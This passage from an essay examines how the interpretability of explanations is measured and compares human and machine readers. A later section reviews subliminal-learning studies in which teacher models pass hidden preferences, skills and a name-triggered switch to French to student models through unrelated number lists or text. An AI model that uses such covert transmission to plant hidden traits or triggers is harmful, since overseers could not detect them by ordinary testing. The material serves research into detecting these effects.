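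The researchers' main conclusion is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their evidence comes from the small language models. One that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) The researchers then added a residual, a second component that can use information outside the concepts, and this closed most of the gap. They trained the two parts so that the residual could not affect what the concept part learned. With the residual switched off, the best of these models did about as badly as the model that used only concepts.

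The accuracy therefore comes largely from a component that can use information the user has no concepts for. The experiments show that an accurate model can have a readable part, but not that a bounded user could follow the whole model. They also did not measure users, since an automatic procedure produced the 623 concepts. Barbiero and colleagues hold that studies of people help to choose the premises, but that checking a model against those premises is formal and needs no such studies. The formal check would then miss any error in the premises about what people can handle.

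### Measuring a person without a theory

Dhurandhar and colleagues do not need premises of this kind. They ask how an observer could know that a target model has understood some information. If the two can communicate, the observer can ask. Otherwise, the observer can only look for a change in the target model's performance. They add that people must also test themselves on a relevant task to be sure they have understood a concept.

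A person can therefore be the target model without anyone knowing how people think. When the factory engineer received his list of rules, the observer needed to know only the yield before and after, not how many rules the engineer could keep in mind.

The definition requires the updated target model to stay in its hypothesis class H. We can apply this requirement to a person without writing down the set of functions a person can represent, which nobody can do. Whatever the engineer believes after reading the rules is something he is capable of believing, so he meets the requirement automatically. But this also means that the requirement no longer rules anything out. Giving him a laptop that runs the complex model would be equivalent to swapping a linear model for a neural network. An observer can prevent this by allowing the same tools in both tests, which requires careful experimental design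 but no measure of human complexity.

So the argument succeeds for the definition itself. But a δ measured this way applies only to the people and explanations tested. An insurer deciding whether to give its staff five rules or fifty wants to know in advance which they can use. To find out, it needs either a trial with its own staff or some general knowledge of what people can take in.

### Are simple models lower bounds on people?

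The two versions of the paper give different reasons for testing the definition on simple machines. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote that human complexity may be hard to characterise. In the revised version, they write that linear models, decision lists and the like "could be perceived as lower bounds on human complexity". This replaces an admission of ignorance about people with a claim about them that could be wrong.

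If the claim were true, people could use any information that a linear model can use, just as a machine with a stack can recognise everything that a machine without one can. An explanation that helped a linear model could then help a person too.

Neither a linear model nor a person is a lower bound on the other, because each can use information that the other can't. A linear model can have thousands of inputs, each with an exact weight, and it can use the fact that its 1,204th weight should be 0.29 and not 0.31. That fact is useless to a person, who can instead learn from an analogy or a story, as a linear model can't.

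The student study supports the same conclusion for decision lists. A computer applies a decision list without mistakes, but the students had the lists and still got 18% of the answers wrong. Unless the lists were wrong in those cases, these readers could not do everything that a decision list does.

The claim is more plausible for very small models. Most people can probably use a linear model with three inputs and whole-number weights, or a list of two rules. But we need a measure of human complexity to say how small a model has to be.

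### Judging a machine by what people can read

In the health-cost example, the target model is linear, but whether the definition applies still depends on a judgement about people. The question is whether the model stayed in the same hypothesis class when the procedure added 19 inputs. A standard measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can separate into two groups in every possible way. For linear classifiers, this is the number of inputs plus one, so 19 new inputs would raise it by 19.

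Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that the procedure does not preserve complexity in this sense. They reply that complexity should be judged by what experts consider interpretable, and that experts can still take in the added variables because there are not hundreds of them. This may well be right, but it is a threshold on human complexity, much like Rao's k, and they offer no test of experts to support it. They also cannot easily drop the threshold. If H contained linear models with any number of inputs, a procedure could add all 264 of the complex model's diagnosis clusters, and the result would still count as the same simple kind of model.

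People also matter whenever someone uses a machine's δ as evidence about human understanding. Dhurandhar and colleagues say the key idea of the framework is that if people can already read the target model, improving it without making it more complex can contribute directly to their understanding. They give three examples of how the definition captures human interpretability, and people have a different role in each. The factory engineer is himself the target model, so his δ is the only one of the three that reflects a change in what a person did. In the book-review example, experts marked the words that should matter, and the score is the share of these words that a sparse linear model misses. It missed 7.9%, compared with 82.6% for words chosen at random. Here people supply the correct answers, and the score does not depend on anyone reading an explanation. In the study of smells, the target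 model is a lasso, and experts looked at its five most important features afterwards.

The revised table also has an entry that names a human as the target model, although its δ is calculated from machine-learning models alone. Bastani and colleagues used the records of 578 patients to predict type II diabetes, with a random forest as the complex model. A standard decision tree had a fidelity to the forest of 0.85, and a tree extracted by their own method reached 0.94. The gap to perfect fidelity fell from 0.15 to 0.06, which gives a δ of 0.4. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that human experts showed similar qualitative gains, but the 0.4 does not measure those gains. A doctor might learn equally well from both trees, or better from the less faithful one if it were smaller.

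## How does the choice of target model change the verdict on an explanation?

As long as the target model stays the same, δ can rank explanations. An experiment with handwritten digits in the 2018 paper shows how. The target model was a nearest-prototype classifier, which stores a set of example images and gives each new image the label of the most similar one. With 200 examples picked at random, it got 74.1% of the test images right. Dhurandhar and colleagues then had five selection methods pick the 200 examples instead. Accuracy rose to 85.2% with ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy, to 79.2% with k-medoids and to 76.3% with MMD-critic, but fell to 70.1% with P-Lasso. The δ values are 0.57, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.15. (The paper's table has 0.73 for k-medoids, which doesn't match its accuracy but leaves the order unchanged.)

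Only the procedure varied, so this order shows how the procedures compare. ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy are the better choices for picking 200 examples for that classifier, but the same 200 images may not be the right ones for a person who wants to learn how the digits vary.

The comparison is unreliable when there are two target models. Suppose a trainee and a specialist receive the same explanation of a model that finds fractures in X-rays. The trainee's error falls from 40% to 20%, for a δ of 0.50. The specialist's error falls from 2.0% to 1.9%, for a δ of 0.95. The specialist's result makes the explanation look almost worthless, although she may have understood it fully and had little left to learn. An observer who tested only her would reject an explanation that prevents 200 of the trainee's mistakes in every 1,000 X-rays.

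As with comparisons across tasks, the reader with the lower (better) δ may avoid fewer mistakes. A specialist whose error rate fell from 2% to 1% would have a lower δ than a trainee whose error rate fell from 40% to 30%, but would avoid only a tenth as many mistakes.

### Opposite rankings

In these examples the explanation helped both readers, but by different amounts. If two target models have different hypothesis classes, the better of two explanations for one model can be the worse for the other.

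In another invented example, a machine has two belts, each of which runs fast or slow. Output is 20 units above average when the belts match and 20 below when they differ. It is also 10 units above average on the day shift and 10 below at night. All combinations are equally common. One target model is linear, with a weight for each belt and one for the shift. The other is a decision tree with up to two levels of splits. Both start by predicting average output every time, so with squared error as the loss, each has an expected loss of 20² + 10² = 500.

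One explanation describes the effect of the belts. The tree can split on the left belt and then the right one, leaving an error of 100 from the effect of the shift. The linear model can't use this explanation. The right belt is as likely to be fast as slow when the left one is fast, so average output is the same whether the left belt is fast or slow, and the best weight for it is zero. Another explanation describes the effect of the shift, which both target models can use to reduce their error to 400.

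| Target model | δ for the belt explanation | δ for the shift explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two-question tree | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The belt explanation is by far the better explanation for the tree, but it does not help the linear model. Averaging the two columns would favour the belt explanation, which would be a bad choice for anyone whose target model is linear.

A different loss function can also change which target model seems to benefit more. Dhurandhar and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to improve two simpler models that predict whether homeowners will fall behind on a line of credit. When they scored the models by accuracy, naive Bayes, which treats each input as separate evidence, benefited slightly more than a single decision tree, with a δ of 0.97 against the tree's 0.98. When they scored the models by AUC, they reported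 that the tree benefited more, with a δ of 0.96 against 0.99 for naive Bayes. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. All the gains were under one percentage point and came without margins of error, so the reversal may be noise. Still, reporting only one of the two measures would have hidden it.

### Five complex models and one target model

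Dhurandhar and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test whether the most accurate complex model is the best source of information. They built five neural networks with about 1.2 million, 670,000, 400,000, 50,000 and 25,000 parameters. The target model was a single-layer network with about 8,000.

The researchers split the training images into halves. They trained each complex model on one half and recorded its confidence on each image in the other half. They then trained the target model on that other half, weighting each image by the recorded confidence. The split was necessary because most of the networks were almost certain about the images they had been trained on. The researchers repeated the procedure for ten random splits.

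The larger a complex model was, the better it did on the test images. All five complex models reduced the target model's error. The network with 50,000 parameters reduced it the most (δ = 0.95), and the largest network reduced it the least (δ = 0.98).

Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the confidence scores. The largest network had a confidence close to 1 for almost 98% of the images, so the weights were almost equal and the target model trained much as it would have without a teacher. Smaller networks were less confident on more images, and their weights showed which images were hard. The network with 25,000 parameters was even less confident, but its weights helped the target model less. The researchers conclude that the improvement depends on both the complex model's performance and the diversity of its confidence scores.

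Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the largest network to an exceptional teacher who can no longer tell which parts of a subject are hard, but their result covers only one way of passing on information, which reduces everything a network has learned to one number per image. They accept that there may be better ways to extract information from the largest network. For example, dividing a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities would spread out the confidence without changing any of the network's answers. This might change which of the five networks is the best teacher.

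The effect is also small. The best teacher removed about 5% of the target model's mistakes, and the largest network removed about 2%. Because the experiment used only one target model, it can't show whether a bigger target model would have learned more from a bigger teacher. The abstract attributes the improvement partly to the teacher's complexity relative to the target model's, but separating relative from absolute complexity requires varying both.

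### Four target models and one complex model

A second experiment varied the target model instead, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The complex model was a deep network with 15 ResNet units (blocks of layers) and an accuracy of 84.5%. The four target models had the same design but only 3, 5, 7 or 9 units. The complex model learned from 30,000 images and the target models from another 20,000. The results are averages over four runs. In the table below, the δ values for weighting come from the paper, and the last three columns are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

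| Units in target model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after weighting | δ for weighting | Points gained | Share of gap to complex model closed | δ for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.15% | 76.27% | 0.88 | 3.1 | 27% | 1.27 |
| 5 | 75.78% | 78.54% | 0.88 | 2.8 | 32% | 1.23 |
| 7 | 78.76% | 81.46% | 0.87 | 2.7 | 47% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 79.90% | 82.09% | 0.89 | 2.2 | 48% | 1.13 |

The four target models benefited almost equally as measured by δ. The 7-unit network was slightly ahead, but the differences are well within the margins of error. The 3-unit network gained the most percentage points, and the 9-unit network closed the largest share of the gap. The trends in these two measures are clearer than in δ, but they run in opposite directions, so which target model the complex model was most interpretable to depends on the measure.

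All four target models did worse with distillation than without a teacher. Distillation has a setting called temperature, which makes the complex model's probabilities more even when it is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. The researchers chose 0.5 after trying values up to 50. For the 9-unit network, every value they tried gave a lower accuracy than training without a teacher. But they tried no values between 0.5 and 3, so they never tested a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

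Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that distillation works poorly for shallower models and best when the small network keeps the large one's depth. This roughly fits the figures, since distillation harmed the 9-unit network least. A distilled model may also do worse because it copies the complex model's mistakes. The complex model was not trained on the 20,000 images and probably misclassified about 15% of them. Weighting keeps the true labels and gives less weight to those in which the complex model has low confidence, whereas distillation replaces them with the complex model's probabilities. But copied mistakes would not explain why the smallest network, which had the most to learn, did worst.

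Distillation did help a different target model. In another experiment, the researchers used measurements from about 100,000 wafers to predict whether the amount of metal etched from each was within specification. A neural network was right 91.2% of the time, but the engineer was more comfortable with decision trees. A decision tree on its own reached 74.3%. Distillation raised this to 75.6% (δ = 0.95), and weighting raised it to 77.1% (δ = 0.89). Distillation would therefore have seemed mildly useful to someone who tested it only on the wafers, but harmful if they had tested it only on CIFAR-10.

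### Usable information

δ compares a target model with its own past. Another measure starts from the information itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much information a particular kind of predictor can use.

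They call the set of available predictors a predictive family, V. It corresponds closely to a hypothesis class, except that its members always predict probabilities. Suppose the predictor has to predict Y from an input X. Each prediction costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. H(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that any member of V can achieve when it sees X, and H(Y | ∅) is the lowest average cost without any input. The usable information is the difference:

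I(X → Y) = H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | X)

For the machine with two belts, suppose the task is only to predict whether the belts match, given their two settings. A linear predictor, which turns a weighted sum of the settings into a probability, can do no better than fifty-fifty. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the settings, so they contain no usable information for it. A two-question tree's loss falls from 1 bit to zero when it is given the settings, so they contain 1 bit of usable information for the tree.

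Suppose someone computes a new input that is 1 if the belts match and 0 if they don't, and gives it to the linear predictor. The predictor can now use the full bit, although the new input adds no fact that wasn't already in the settings. A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that processing X can't increase Shannon information. But processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does, and this matches what people ordinarily expect of a good explanation. A teacher who restates a proof more clearly helps more students follow it, without adding anything the original didn't imply.

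Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include the option of ignoring the input, and they then use the best predictor in the family. It therefore measures what the most successful reader of a given kind could do with the information. Because δ measures what one particular reader did with it, a bad lesson can push δ above 1. A procedure could look excellent by usable information but poor by δ if the information is there but hardly anyone uses it properly.

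### Larger families of predictors

If the family V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger family never has a higher prediction loss, either with the input or without it. Usable information is the difference between these two losses, so it can rise or fall as the family grows.

Suppose a forecaster can only say "90% likely" or "10% likely" when predicting a fair coin toss, and the input reveals the result. Without the input, the forecaster's log loss is 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, for an average of 1.74. With the input, the loss is always 0.15. The usable information is therefore about 1.6 bits, even though a coin toss contains only 1 bit in Shannon's sense. If the forecaster learns to use every probability, the usable information falls to 1 bit. This larger family of predictions gives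 better forecasts both with and without the input, but, as with the specialist, the input helps less because the forecaster starts from a better position.

*Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, states that the usable information for a limited family is less than the Shannon information. This requires that the family can predict as well as possible when it has no input, a condition the forecaster violates. For families that meet the condition, usable information never exceeds the Shannon information and never falls as the family grows.

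The family's size also matters in practice because researchers have to estimate usable information from a limited sample. A very large family can fit noise in the sample, while a very small one may miss the real relationship. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error in terms of the family's Rademacher complexity. This bound is available for linear predictors, whose complexity is known, but applying it to a human reader would again require a measure of human complexity.

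### The same text for people and machines

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, argue that bits of usable information can be used to compare model families, provided that X and Y stay the same. They suspected that Etsy sellers had begun, deliberately or not, to write in ways that influence AI shopping agents, so they used the measure to study over six million product listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

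GPT-5-mini, a language model, decided whether to select or pass over each product. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict these decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. In a balanced sample, where half the decisions were to select, a listing could contribute at most 1 bit. Listings from before the release contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision. Later ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini reword old listings without changing the facts, the increase was only 0.018 bits, so AI-written prose probably doesn't account for the change.

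They also asked people to evaluate old and new listings and estimate how likely it was that someone else who had read the listing could predict their choice. By this measure, the new listings contained 0.015 bits less information for people, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.044 to an increase of 0.014. A researcher would have concluded that the listings had become more informative if they had used a language model to judge them, but would have found no clear change if they had asked people.

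This is good evidence that the two kinds of reader can give different verdicts on the same text, but more than the reader differed between the two results. Y changed along with the family, from what a machine would choose to what people would choose. The methods also differed, with one result coming from trained predictors and the other from people's own estimates. The data are also observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

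### Who reads an explanation in practice?

A deployed system usually has several readers. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles that a person or a machine may have in relation to a machine-learning system, and they say their informal definition of interpretability is compatible with δ. One of their scenarios is a lender that uses a model to assess applicants. The right-hand column below, which is not from their paper, suggests a task on which an observer could measure δ for each role.

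| Role | In the loan scenario | A task for measuring δ |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developers of the model | Finding the cases where the model is wrong |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | Entering the right data and answering questions correctly |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide how to use the output | Making loans that borrowers repay |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Choosing a change that would reverse a refusal |
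| Data-subjects | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the model | Predicting what deleting their records would change |
| Examiners | Regulators and the ombudsman | Identifying decisions that broke the rules |

The role therefore determines the task, the loss and the target distribution as well as the target model. An applicant cares about cases close to their own, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about applicants in general. Suppose an explanation shows that the model gives the most weight to how long someone has had a bank account. This could help a regulator who suspects the model disadvantages recent immigrants, but an applicant who opened an account last year can't do much with it.

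Tomsett and colleagues point out that data-subjects do not see the system's outputs unless they also operate it. Explanations of individual decisions are therefore no use to them, and they need to know how the system uses its training data. If someone has their record deleted, a nearest-neighbours model changes at once because it uses the stored records directly, but a neural network does not change until its owners retrain it.

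An examiner who investigates an old decision needs the explanation the system would have given at the time. If the model has changed since, a δ measured on the current version is weak evidence of whether the original explanation was good. Tomsett and colleagues note that keeping the old behaviour available can take a lot of resources for systems that learn continuously.

It isn't always obvious who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues could not easily agree on whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision when a system advises a doctor on treatment. The doctor might need to know how reliable the recommendation is for this kind of patient, while the patient might need to compare a longer life with a more comfortable one. An explanation that serves one well may leave out what the other needs.

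Readers can also have opposing interests. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will manipulate it. In a military scenario, the person a recognition system is meant to identify would want to know how to avoid it, and a low δ for that reader would be a failure for the system's owners. Under the formula, every improvement counts as good, so the observer has to decide whose improvement is desirable.

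### Readers named in law

European law already specifies who must be able to understand some AI systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the people or organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision is based on certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

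The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force in July 2026. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and by 12 months for the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It is less clear that the postponement covers Article 86, which creates a right for affected people and is in a different chapter of the Act.

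A δ measured on a lasso or a decision tree can't show that a system meets these requirements, because none of the readers in the three articles is a statistical model. A good result with one human reader isn't enough either, because the employee who oversees a credit model can be trained and see hundreds of cases, while a refused applicant may see a single letter. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, the employee is an operator or executor and the applicant is a decision-subject.

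The three articles also set no minimum improvement and no baseline for measuring it. The word "correctly" in Article 14 comes closest to a performance requirement, since an observer could test whether staff interpret outputs correctly. An explanation could be "clear and meaningful" under Article 86 without improving the applicant's performance at any task. Technical standards might eventually make providers' duties more specific, but according to the recitals of the Omnibus, delays in preparing those standards are one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

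### What a report of an evaluation should state

A δ without its context can be impossible to interpret, even for the same procedure and target model. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave MMD-critic a δ of 0.24 in 2017, which makes it look excellent, but 0.92 in the revision, which makes it look barely better than chance selection. Both versions describe a nearest-prototype classifier with 200 prototypes, training sets of 1,500 images and test sets of 5,420. The revision also gives the accuracies before and after, so readers can check the new figure, but the 2017 paper gives only the ratio.

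The summary table in the revision names the procedure, the dataset and the measure of performance. But it lists the target model simply as "Human" for both a semiconductor engineer and a group of students, and it leaves out the errors from which each δ comes. It follows from the definition, and from the cases above, that a report of an evaluation should include at least the following:

- The target model. For people, this means their role, their experience, how many took part, how long they had and what tools they could use. For a machine, it means the type of model and the limits on its size and inputs, since these determine whether the updated model is still in the same hypothesis class.
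- What the target model had to work with beforehand, such as its own training, a random selection of examples or nothing at all.
- The cases used for the test, and whether some counted more than others.
- The task and the loss function, with results for any other measure that a reader in that role would care about.
- The complex model, its own error on the same cases, and the procedure with its settings.
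- The target model's error before and after, with margins of error, and not only the ratio between them.

If the evaluation measures usable information, the report also needs to include the predictive family and its loss without any input, because a high loss at that baseline can inflate the result.

For the smallest target model on CIFAR-10, a short report could read: "We weighted 20,000 training images by the confidence of a network with 84.5% accuracy. On 9,500 test images, this reduced the error of a 3-unit network from 26.9% to 23.7%, averaged over four runs, for a δ of 0.88. Distillation from the same network, at a temperature of 0.5, increased the error to 34.2%."

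## Does better performance show that the target model understood?

The 3-unit network made fewer mistakes after it was trained with the complex model's help, but it may not have learned anything about that model. This is a serious objection to δ as a measure of interpretability, because the definition is based on lower error on a task, which a target model can achieve without any knowledge of how the complex model works.

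A test can measure at least three things. The first is the reader's success on the task, which is what δ usually measures. The second is fidelity, which is how often the reader correctly predicts the complex model's outputs, including its mistakes. The third is whether the reader can correctly explain the complex model's reasons. An invented case shows how a reader can improve on the first measure and fail on the other two.

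A clinic has a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The model relies on how far away they live and has no information about the day of the week. To explain the model to its receptionist, the clinic shows her the ten past appointments that the model rated riskiest. All ten patients live far away, but she notices only that most of the appointments were on Mondays, which is a coincidence. She concludes that the model predicts that patients will miss Monday appointments. The clinic then tests her on 100 new appointments.

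| Appointments | What happened | Model's prediction | Receptionist before | Receptionist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nearby patients, other days | Attended | Attend | Attend | Attend |
| 20 distant patients, other days | Missed | Miss | Attend | Attend |
| 20 nearby patients, Mondays | Missed | Attend | Attend | Miss |

Her mistakes fall from 40 to 20, so δ is 0.5. But her predictions now match the model's on only 60 appointments, down from 80, and her account of how it makes predictions is wrong. She improved because patients at this clinic tend to miss Monday appointments, a pattern the model hasn't learned.

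When the model is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so her accuracy and her agreement with the model can differ only because of cases where the model is wrong. The difference cannot exceed the model's error rate, which is 20% here. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reader who does well on the task must also predict the model well, though the reader could still be wrong about its reasons.

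### Agreement by accident

When only outputs are visible, *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* defines understanding by fidelity alone, so system A understands system B on a case if their outputs nearly agree. It measures understanding over many cases by the share in which the outputs nearly agree.

By this definition, the receptionist understood 80% of the model's decisions before the clinic had shown her anything, because she expected everyone to attend, and only 60% afterwards. Someone tossing a coin would count as understanding about half of the decisions, because the definition doesn't require A to know anything about B. The δ of Dhurandhar and colleagues avoids this particular problem, because a reader who agreed with the model all along gets no credit for it.

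The 2021 paper also has a stricter definition for systems whose intermediate steps are visible. Under this definition, A's steps must include a sequence that nearly matches B's, step by step. The receptionist would fail, because nothing in her reasoning corresponds to the model's use of distance. Two systems are also much less likely to agree by accident at every step than on a yes-or-no answer.

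This is hard to apply to people. The paper gives the example of a handwritten 4, which a person might recognise as an angle with a line through it, as a plus sign with an extra stroke, or at a glance without noticing any parts. Nobody can list all of these processes or write them down as formulas, so the paper relies instead on showing users what each part of a network responds to and asking whether it matches a meaningful concept. A user who finds the pattern meaningful may still be wrong about what that part of the network computes.

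### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Fidelity, as used here, is about outputs rather than reasons. The receptionist's explanation is plausible to anyone who has worked at the clinic on a Monday, but it is not faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call on researchers to distinguish more clearly between the criteria an explanation should meet. δ can conflate these criteria because the observer chooses how to measure performance. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest checking whether the informed target model captures what people already believe as one way to measure improvement. That measure rewards plausibility. If a model judged book reviews by the author's name, a faithful explanation would list names and score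 badly, while an unfaithful one that listed words like "brilliant" and "dull" would score well.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet. If the clinic's model also gave a little weight to age, an explanation that mentioned only distance would be incomplete but far more faithful than one about Mondays. An observer could in principle calculate a δ from such a scale, but would first need to know how the model works, and δ was designed to avoid that requirement.

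### Distillation between opaque networks

The receptionist could tell us what she had learned, even if it was wrong, but if the target model is a neural network, we may not be able to find out what it has learned.

Defensive distillation, the procedure with a δ of 1.27, is an example. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are not considered interpretable, but they argue that distillation counts as an interpretable procedure if the target model is a deep network. Distillation has a γ of 0.8, so it reduces the extra error from deliberately altered images by a fifth.

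If the error on ordinary images had fallen by 27% instead of rising, δ would have been 0.73, a better score than the factory engineer's 0.95. The engineer could read his rules, but nobody could have read either network or the information passed between them. This would still fit the definition, which only concerns whether the information was interpretable to the second network. A good δ for an opaque target model is therefore no evidence that anyone understood the information.

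### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seemed unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models.

The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love wolves, for example, and to bring this love into its answers. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a copy of the original model, without the instruction. The researchers train it on 10,000 of the teacher's replies and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

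Wolves appeared in 8.9% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, before this training and in as many as 50.4% afterwards. An observer who counted every answer without a wolf as an error would get a δ of 0.54.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. The 50.4% came from a medium-sized correction. Much smaller or larger corrections transferred little or nothing, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. During training, each list of numbers followed a standard message saying that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant. When the researchers left this message out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

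Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed set of values, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector changes the model's answers about animals and, slightly, the numbers it generates. A student trained to generate the same numbers acquires a similar vector, and so the preference. In a different base model, the vector for cats would affect numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers would not produce the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

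A shared base model helps a great deal but may not be essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with Pythia, a family of small language models. When the teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in a control group. The median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both initial weights and the order of training data, 19% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. They also found some transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA.

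To look for the signal in the numbers, they also counted how often a teacher began its replies with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. A person could therefore find much of the signal by counting, at least in Pythia, but couldn't tell from the counts that the teacher loved dogs.

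Even the student's behaviour leaves it unclear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has acquired only the concept of the animal. Some students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine as their favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's.

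### A skill hidden in ordinary text

A preference has no right answer, so it fits awkwardly with a definition based on errors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) instead tested the skill of counting how often a given letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. They trained a teacher on 39,600 examples with answers, then had it respond to unrelated instructions. They removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling and trained a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the remaining responses.

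The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's responses to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the improvement came from something in the teacher's responses. When the researchers restricted LoRA to one type of layer in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. Its error rate had fallen from 72.7% to 40.2%, which gives a δ of 40.2/72.7, or 0.55.

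Dubiński and colleagues also gave the original model instructions for the task. The best one was to go through the text one character at a time and keep a running count. This is good advice for a person, but it raised the model's accuracy only to 29.8%, for a δ of 0.97. By the definition, the unrelated responses therefore explained letter counting to this model far better than a clear description of the method did. They didn't test people on the responses, but reading them seems unlikely to teach anyone to count letters.

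Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a different base model, did not improve when trained on a Qwen teacher's responses. It scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. It could learn the task, since training on the examples themselves raised its score to 80.9%. However, the comparison with the Qwen student is not entirely fair, because Nemotron started near the roughly 9% expected from guessing. It may have had no skill to strengthen, whereas the Qwen student started with some.

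A harder skill did not transfer through text. The researchers trained another teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly weighted neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The student learned from the teacher's word lists and its responses to unrelated instructions. It learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model had done in only 3 of 3,000 cases, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the outputs. When it learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words, its predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and do not claim that it matters in ordinary training.

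The letter-counting student passes two of the three tests. It improved on the task, and its fidelity must have risen too. The teacher was right 95.2% of the time, so the student agreed with it on at most 32.1% of the questions before training and at least 55% afterwards. The student fails the third test because we have no account from it of the teacher's reasons, and its weights are as hard to read as the teacher's.

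### How far the replies reach

Dhurandhar and colleagues answer the objection by saying that an observer who cannot communicate with the target model has only its performance to go on. They are right, so the definition has to rely on some kind of performance. But it doesn't follow that performance on the original task is the right kind, or that a gain reveals anything about the complex model. To find out whether the complex model contributed, the observer needs a control like the one in the letter-counting experiment. The clinic could have shown another receptionist ten missed appointments picked without the model's help. If she had improved just as much, the model's ratings would have added nothing.

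Performance also shows only what the observer thinks to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned only from the teacher's number sequences, and the probabilities behind them, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. A test without any women's names would have missed this behavior.

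Another reply is that the observer can choose a different measure. The definition allows the loss to be disagreement with the complex model, which was the measure used to give the diabetes decision tree a δ of 0.4. With that measure, the receptionist's disagreement rises from 20% to 40%, so her δ changes from 0.5 to 2. Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest using counterfactual questions to test how well a procedure conveys causes. If the clinic asked her what the model would predict for the same patient on a Tuesday, or at a closer address, her answers would reveal her mistake.

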